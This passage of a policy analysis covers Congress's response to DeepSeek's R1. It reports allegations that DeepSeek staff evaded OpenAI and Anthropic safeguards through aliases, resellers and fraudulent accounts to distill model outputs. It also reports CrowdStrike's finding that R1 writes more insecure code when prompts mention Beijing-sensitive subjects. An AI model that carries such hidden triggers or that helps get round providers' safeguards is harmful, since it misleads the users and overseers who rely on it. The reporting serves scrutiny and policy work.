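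Similar wording is weaker evidence of copying. OpenAI told the committee that R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled those of its own models. But the web contains a lot of ChatGPT-generated text, and a model trained on web pages will pick up some of ChatGPT's patterns even if the developer never opened an OpenAI account.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In January 2025 OpenAI said only that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). It was much more definite in its letter to the committee that spring, saying DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's safeguards to extract reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. American executives also told the committee that DeepSeek's staff had used aliases and foreign banking channels to buy dozens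 of accounts.

The committee called this "unlawful", but the only rules it cited were OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using the company's outputs to build competing models. Breaking those terms may give OpenAI grounds to sue without being a crime. CyberScoop noted the irony that OpenAI faces lawsuits accusing it of training on other people's work without permission. Those lawsuits make it harder for OpenAI's defenders to accuse DeepSeek of "stealing", though they don't excuse what DeepSeek did.

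On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to copy its models. OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defenses, according to the Taipei Times (2026). These included routing requests through third parties and buying access from unauthorized resellers, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a summary of the memo by FDD, a Washington research institute. FDD argued that such copying contradicted DeepSeek's low reported costs, but V3's figure of 2.788 million chip-hours could be accurate even if some of the training material came from ChatGPT. Copying would instead cast doubt on whether DeepSeek could have built R1 so cheaply without American models to learn from.

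Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000 of those exchanges, or roughly 1%, compared with 3.4 million for Moonshot and more than 13 million for MiniMax. A law that named only DeepSeek would leave out nearly all the copying that Anthropic reported.

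But even 150,000 exchanges could be useful. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples and used the same set to make its smaller distilled models. If each exchange with Claude became one example, the exchanges would make up nearly a fifth of a set that size. In some exchanges, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. In others, it asked for harmless replacements for politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thought would help DeepSeek train its own models to avoid those subjects. Anthropic did not date the exchanges, so they may have contributed to a later model than R1.

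Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek and has long supported export controls, argued that distillation strengthens the case for them. It said people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls don't work, when much of that progress comes from American models, and that large-scale copying also needs advanced chips. The first point is reasonable. The second is less convincing, because Claude's answers come from chips that Anthropic pays for, and a developer that starts with good answers can use less computing power to find its own. Chip controls therefore give a company more reason to copy, even though they limit what it can do with the copied material.

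By April 2026 the White House had taken up the complaint. In a memo described by ASIS International, Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese and other foreign developers of distillation campaigns. OpenAI and Anthropic have since told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they detected such activity from China.

### What DeepSeek denied

When the journal Nature reviewed DeepSeek's R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In the updated paper, it said that V3's base version had been trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately included such material in the last phase of that training.

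The denial covers copied reasoning but doesn't directly address OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek's staff used OpenAI's models as graders and filters. In the paper, DeepSeek says it used V3 to judge answers that a simple program could not check. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because DeepSeek has not published its training data and the American companies have not published their logs. The University of Michigan's *Unpacking DeepSeek* made this point early in the dispute and added that OpenAI would have the burden of proof in court.

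Two outside researchers gave DeepSeek some support. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as any publication could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper for Nature, thought other laboratories' results with DeepSeek's method showed that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI examples, though he could not be completely sure that R1's training had included none.

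Some people in Washington have dropped these qualifications. In written testimony to the Select Committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated as fact that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1. The evidence suggests only that DeepSeek's staff very probably extracted material from American models against the rules. Nobody outside the companies knows how much that material contributed to R1.

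### The link to China Mobile

DeepSeek's privacy policy confirms that users' data goes to servers in China. The committee also claimed that the data travels through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Feroot had found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The committee presented the flow of Americans' data through this infrastructure as established in its summary, but acknowledged later in the report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed".

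The committee's heading also referred to the app, although Feroot's finding concerned the website's login page. A person who used DeepSeek only on a phone might never have loaded that page. The service is still unsafe for confidential work, since the data ends up in China whichever telecom company carries it.

The committee separately criticized the phone app for sending much of its data without proper encryption, so criminals or other governments could intercept it before it reached China. DeepSeek could fix this with an ordinary software update, but that would not change what data Beijing could demand. The committee also objected to the app's tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent. CyberScoop observed that many American apps also contain many trackers.

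### How Promptfoo got 85%

The committee reported that DeepSeek changes or suppresses its answers on politically sensitive subjects in 85% of cases. The press release gave the figure as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses", and the Taipei Times (2025) gave it as up to 85% of responses. Both left out the limit to politically sensitive subjects, so readers could take the figure to cover DeepSeek's answers on any subject.

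*1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* described a January 2025 test of DeepSeek's R1 model by Ian Webster, who runs Promptfoo. Webster wrote some questions that he expected China's government to censor and used software to generate more like them, for a total of 1,360, about 20 on each subject. One asked how to get around media restrictions in Taipei to broadcast pro-independence messages. R1 gave a stock refusal to 1,156 of the questions, or 85%. Webster found that most of the questions it did not refuse were not specific enough to China.

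The test therefore measured how often R1 refused questions that Webster had picked because he expected it to refuse them. That is a fair way to find out what a model censors, but it doesn't measure the share of ordinary conversations affected. He had not yet run the same test on an American model, which might also have refused to help someone break local rules.

Webster counted an answer as censored if it lacked the reasoning that R1 normally writes first. This works for stock refusals, but it would not catch an answer that reasoned at length and then slanted the facts. The test could therefore also understate covert manipulation, the problem that worried the committee most. R1's answers were also inconsistent. Journalists who tried some of the same questions got detailed answers where Promptfoo had got refusals, according to Kowatek's *The questions the Chinese government doesn't want DeepSeek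 AI to answer*.

Chinese models refuse political questions much more often than foreign ones, and their answers are shorter and less accurate, though the difference shrinks on less sensitive subjects. Some of R1's censorship is in its weights, so running the model on American servers would not remove it, but retraining can. The American company Perplexity identified about 300 subjects that China censors and retrained R1 to answer questions about them without making it worse overall, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. An agency that wanted R1's reasoning ability without the censorship could have used that version.

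### Insecure code and weak safeguards

The best evidence for keeping even the downloaded weights out of government appeared seven months after the committee's report. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike ran the full R1 on its own computer and asked it to write software. As Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick, R1 was about as good at coding as Western models. But when a prompt mentioned a subject Beijing considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws.

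Few agency testers would think to mention Falun Gong when requesting payroll software, so they could miss the problem. The size of the effect is also hard to judge, because a 50% increase could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 20% to 30%. CrowdStrike could not determine the cause. DeepSeek might have planted the behavior, but training a model to react badly to certain subjects could also worsen its work on unrelated tasks that mention them.

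Moolenaar wanted the Commerce Department to write rules for the use of Chinese models in particular American industries. The CrowdStrike result he cited is a reason to ask for testing wherever R1 writes important code. It gives less support to restricting Alibaba's and Tencent's models, which he also named, because the test was of R1.

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of its R1 paper that Nature published, DeepSeek rated the model's resistance to harmful requests as moderate and comparable to that of GPT-4o from May 2024. It reported better results when a separate risk control system supervised the model. Someone who downloads only the weights would have to supply such a system, so by DeepSeek's own account the open model is less safe than the supervised service.

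### The three-month lead

The committee opened its report by quoting an unnamed American AI executive who said the country's lead was "closer to three months" than to the 18 months some in the industry claimed. The committee gave no evidence for this estimate and did not explain how the executive had measured the lead. An executive who wants faster permits or tighter controls on Chinese rivals also has a reason to tell Congress that the lead is short.

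A rough way to measure how far R1 trailed American models is to count the months between its release and that of the earliest American model it matched. On competition mathematics, R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for a version of OpenAI's o1 dated 17 December 2024, five weeks before R1 came out. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, R1 scored 30.1% and trailed a version of GPT-4o that was eight months older, from May 2024, which had scored 38.2%.

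Three months was therefore a defensible guess for early 2025, but the gap was shorter in mathematics and much longer in factual knowledge. Release dates also leave out finished models that companies had not yet released, so the real American lead may have been longer. Kratsios warned in his 2026 memo that distilled models can appear to match American ones on selected tests. If R1 learned partly from American models' answers, its scores overstate how soon DeepSeek could have overtaken those models.

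## Whether DeepSeek changed what Congress was already doing

DeepSeek gave Congress a new target and a reason to act faster, but it prompted few new proposals. Members had put forward versions of most of their 2025 proposals before R1 came out, in some cases only weeks before. The bans on DeepSeek's own products are the clear exception. The shock probably also made some proposals harsher and drew more attention to chip controls. It did not visibly help the Senate's main bill on catastrophic AI risks, which had expired 17 days before R1's release.

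### Earlier versions of the 2025 proposals

The complaint that chip rules were too weak dates from 2023. That year, Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the Select Committee, and Krishnamoorthi sent the Commerce Department a letter asking it to tighten the October 2022 controls (House Select Committee on China, *Administration must strengthen export controls to maintain technological edge over Chinese military*). In December 2024, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi complained of loopholes in a newer chip rule (ThePrint, *US lawmakers criticise loopholes in new export control rules*, 2024).

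They wrote again on 2 January 2025, this time to support the coming AI Diffusion Rule and ask for stricter limits in it. The House Select Committee on China's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Calling For Redlines* (2025) proposed that no country with a Chinese military base should receive advanced American chips. It also proposed restricting access to the weights of powerful closed models in any country that hosted Huawei's cloud infrastructure.

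Four weeks later the same two members wrote to Waltz about DeepSeek (copy from the House Select Committee on the CCP). They said its use of the H800 showed what their committee "has long argued" about updating the controls, and they cited the 2 January letter as proof. Their claim was fair, since on 17 January, three days before DeepSeek released R1, Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* had described members of both parties working together on chip controls.

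Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had also sponsored the ENFORCE Act of May 2024 with Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat. The bill would have given the Bureau of Industry and Security authority to control exports of AI systems as well as chips, according to the House Select Committee on China's *ENFORCE Act* (2024). McCaul's committee approved it 43 to 3, but LegiScan's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) lists no action after that. The bill would not have covered R1, which came from China, because it concerned exports of American technology.

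Hawley already wanted to separate US and Chinese technology in 2019, when he introduced the China Technology Transfer Control Act. It would have required a licence to export nearly 15 "core technologies", including AI, to China (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Sen. Hawley Introduces Bill to Stop the Chinese Military’s Acquisition* (2019)). Congress was also urged to build AI faster in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises it, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation (The Washington Times, 2025).

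The forerunner with the least connection to China was S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, and four other senators introduced on 19 December 2024. They presented it as the first bill to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Hawley and Blumenthal adopted nine months later.

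Under the text of Romney's bill reproduced by AGORA, developers would have had to test whether such a model made it easier to create a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber threat. A new Commerce Department office would have had up to 90 days to review the results and could have forbidden the model's release. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill includes no such power. Its tests would cover deception and loss of control, whereas Romney's bill barred the office from requiring tests for anything beyond the five listed threats.

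S. 5616 would also have made chip sellers and cloud companies check who their foreign customers were and where those customers would use the product. Less than seven weeks after the bill was introduced, Warren and Hawley asked Lutnick for customer checks and presented them as a response to DeepSeek. The bill had expired on 3 January 2025, when the old Congress ended and Romney left the Senate.

### What R1 added

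The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act would not have been written without DeepSeek, although its sponsors modeled it on the TikTok law. Nor would the Select Committee have opened its investigation, or the House's Chief Administrative Officer have prohibited use of DeepSeek in the House, a ban described in Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

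In other cases R1 was more of an occasion for a bill than the reason for it. On 7 February 2025 Representative Mark Green, a Tennessee Republican, introduced H.R. 1122, an export control bill with the same title as Hawley's from 2019. He cited DeepSeek as a recent example of malign Chinese influence, along with TikTok and RedNote, another Chinese app (Crowell & Moring's *China Technology Transfer Control Act Introduced to Strengthen Export Controls* (2025)). DeepSeek made his argument more topical, but he could have made it by citing only TikTok.

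S. 321 is harder to judge. The Internet Governance Project's *Reporter* (2025) places it in a series of American restrictions that includes the removal of Chinese telecom carriers, Biden's limits on investment in China and the law forcing a sale of TikTok. Hawley's aim was therefore familiar, but he went from export licences in 2019 to outright bans in 2025, which also covered joint research and imports. R1 very likely explains some of that escalation, because an import ban on Chinese AI would have had little point before Americans wanted to import any.

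DeepSeek changed the mood in Washington more than it changed priorities. From the New World's *How DC Missed DeepSeek* is by a policy writer who was there. He never heard the company mentioned in Washington in 2024, and he thought the talking points afterward, export controls and infrastructure, "stayed the same". He was disappointed partly because he wanted more money for smaller American AI projects. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, also described continuity, but with approval. On the day of the market fall, he told the Senate that DeepSeek was "precisely why" he had made AI a priority in the previous Congress (Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later, Mintz's *DeepSeek’s Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025) reported no sign that the new Congress would speed up AI legislation.

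Bills on other Chinese products offer a rough comparison, because those products had no event comparable to R1's release. In *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief*, Zhang (2025) counted 30 substantive bills on technology decoupling between January and early August 2025, covering cars, drones, routers and batteries as well as AI. Only three had passed either chamber. Those concerned routers, communications licences and batteries, and none concerned DeepSeek, despite the record stock market loss that followed R1.

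### The bills and letters of early 2025

The table covers bills and letters from January to June 2025 that name DeepSeek, that their authors linked to it, or that grew out of the wider response to it.

| Date | Measure | What it would restrict | Harm in view | Duty on American AI developers | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi's letter to Waltz | H20 sales; Chinese AI in federal purchasing and critical infrastructure | Chinese progress in AI; loss of Americans' data | None | H20 restriction from April to July |
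| 29 January | S. 321 | Most AI trade and research with China, and some investment | American money and data strengthening China | No testing, but a ban on working with China | Committee referral |
| 3 February | Warren and Hawley's letter to Lutnick | Sales of H20s and memory; sales to disguised buyers | Computing power for China's military and police | None | Same H20 restriction |
| 7 February | H.R. 1121, with S. 765 on 27 February | DeepSeek's app on federal devices | Espionage | None | Committee referral; related bans in the December defense act |
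| 7 February | H.R. 1122 | Exports of sensitive technology to China | Malign use of American technology | No testing, but export limits | Not law by August 2025 |
| 3 March | LaHood and Gottheimer's letters to governors | DeepSeek on state devices | Loss of data to China | None | Texas, New York and Virginia already had bans |
| 16 April | Select Committee's letter to Nvidia | Nothing directly | Advanced chips reaching DeepSeek | None | Committee later obtained Nvidia records |
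| May | Chip Security Act | Chip exports without location checks | Smuggling | None; the duty falls on chip exporters | In the package for the 2027 defense act |
| May | S. 1638 | AI applications from adversary countries | Adversaries' AI in American systems | None | Not law by August 2025 |
| 25 June | No Adversarial AI Act (H.R. 4142, S. 2177) | Federal use of AI from four countries | Adversaries' AI in federal systems | None | Not law |

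None of the ten would require an American company to test a model for danger or report the results. Four deal with Chinese products, four deal with exports to China, and S. 321 and the letter to Waltz deal with both. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) accurately lists S. 321 under "Restrictions on Developers", but the bill restricts whom developers may work with and does not address how dangerous their models are.

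The H20 restriction came within three months of the letters, and no bill in the table had left committee by then. But the letters may have made no difference, since the administration was reviewing export controls anyway.

This pattern is partly a result of how the entries were chosen. Measures prompted by a Chinese product will mostly be about China, so the lack of duties on American developers is less surprising than it looks. A later end date would still leave out Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, because it does not mention DeepSeek.

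Counting only bills and letters also leaves out the argument for building faster, which members made mainly in hearings. A stricter rule would make the table much shorter. On 1 July 2025, the Congressional Research Service named only H.R. 1121 and S. 765 as DeepSeek legislation, and these are the House and Senate versions of one proposed device ban.

### Whether chip controls are racing or caution

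Half of the entries would restrict exports, so the classification of chip controls matters a lot, and people who agree on a control's effects can still disagree about its purpose. Critics classify the controls as racing because they are meant to preserve an American lead. Mark Beall's argument that controls could leave room for safety rules supports classifying them as cautious.

The sponsors mostly talked about America's lead over China. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi praised the 2022 controls for protecting American "technological leadership" and the US military's edge over China's. Moolenaar said in July 2025 that the controls should keep China's military "from leapfrogging ahead with U.S. hardware" (Nextgov, *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*, 2025). McCaul, promoting the ENFORCE Act, compared AI's potential to the Manhattan Project (House Foreign Affairs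 Committee).

Some of their reasons had little to do with who was ahead. In the letter of 2 January, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi said the Chinese Communist Party used American AI technology to build up its army, hack the United States and oppress its own citizens. Someone could want to prevent that even if the United States had no AI industry to protect, but it is an objection to China having the technology and would not justify slowing an American company.

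The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule also fits poorly with the cautious reading. The rule covered model weights as well as chips, so it went further than the chip bills toward addressing dangerous AI. The Select Committee's leaders supported it in January 2025, but in a later letter the committee's chairman called the decision not to enforce it "an important action", while still praising chip controls for preserving America's "technological edge" (House Select Committee on China). The change of president probably explains this reversal better than R1 does.

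S. 5616 is the best evidence for the other side, because Romney and his colleagues put checks on chip buyers in a bill about catastrophic misuse. The bill also aimed to help American industry "develop and maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries", but it set safety requirements for developers as well. The chip measures of 2025 address only China, so their sponsors are, by their own account, racing, even if someone might later put the time gained to good use.

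*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used software to sort AI proposals by topic. The GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act had almost identical profiles, with weights of 0.31 and 0.32 on the same leading topic. The Diffusion Rule was spread more evenly, with no topic above 0.16. This suggests that the two bills use similar language and that the rule covered more topics. But similar language does not show that sponsors share a goal, because one who wants to win and one who wants to buy time could write the same licensing clause.

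Talk of an AI race could also use up the extra time that a lead is supposed to provide. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of an AI race takes hold. Anyone who supports chip controls out of caution therefore has a reason to care how the sponsors of those controls describe them.

### Congress after Sputnik

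Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said R1 was AI's "Sputnik moment", and many in Washington repeated the phrase. Adam Thierer told the House Science hearing that his worst fears had come true, in testimony published by the R Street Institute. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, was calmer and thought the country was "on the right track", Bloomberg Government reported. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* argued that DeepSeek was not a turning point.

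The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. By the following September, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. The first statute against DeepSeek took about as long, some eleven months from R1's release to the defense act of December 2025. But while Congress built up American science after Sputnik, the DeepSeek provisions required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to remove a Chinese company's products. *Amidst the frenzy over DeepSeek AI, US federal science and tech policy* (He, 2025) points out that federal support for research was shrinking in early 2025.

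The comparison slightly overstates Sputnik's effect on Congress in 1958, because Sputnik was partly an opportunity to pass measures that members already supported. Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both Alabama Democrats, had wanted federal aid for education for years, and after Sputnik they could present it as defense. But Sputnik also showed that the Soviet Union had rockets powerful enough to threaten American cities. R1 showed that a Chinese company could nearly match products Americans could already buy, which is a weaker reason to create a new agency.

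### Studies of DeepSeek's effect on policy

Researchers have studied DeepSeek's effect on American policy much less than its effect on share prices, the subject of *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The most useful evidence on Congress is a count of bills by Zhang of the Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank. Among 12,624 pieces of legislation, he found 247 bills with substantive provisions on China. Democrats sponsored 12 of the 30 technology bills but only 48 of all 247, so technology drew more bipartisan interest than China legislation as a whole. He concluded that technology decoupling continued work begun in the two previous Congresses.

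That conclusion fits the history of the individual bills, but the count can't measure DeepSeek's contribution. It starts in January 2025, so there is no earlier total to compare it with, and a minor reporting requirement counts the same as a sweeping ban. ICAS's later *L.E.A.D. Legislative Brief* found that China bills made up a larger share of all legislation in the second half of 2025 than in the first. DeepSeek's own effect should have been fading by then, though bills take time to write and the trade dispute then under way may also have raised the share.

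Two studies of political language cover the years just before R1. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, submitted in November 2024, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) analyzed 25 speeches and similar statements to see how American officials came to treat AI as a security issue. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Both show that officials already had ways of talking about AI that DeepSeek could reinforce, but the material they cover ends too early to show whether it did.

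*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) comes closer to the question by arguing that arms-race language has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation. It cites Cruz and Cantwell, who both spoke of beating China at the May 2025 hearing. But it also cites Biden's farewell address, given five days before R1 came out, in which he said that America and not China must lead in AI. The arms-race argument did not always succeed, either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

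A researcher could repeat the study of Senate hearings using those from 2025 and look for a change. It would be hard to attribute any change to DeepSeek, because the company released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office and less than three weeks after Republicans took control of the Senate.
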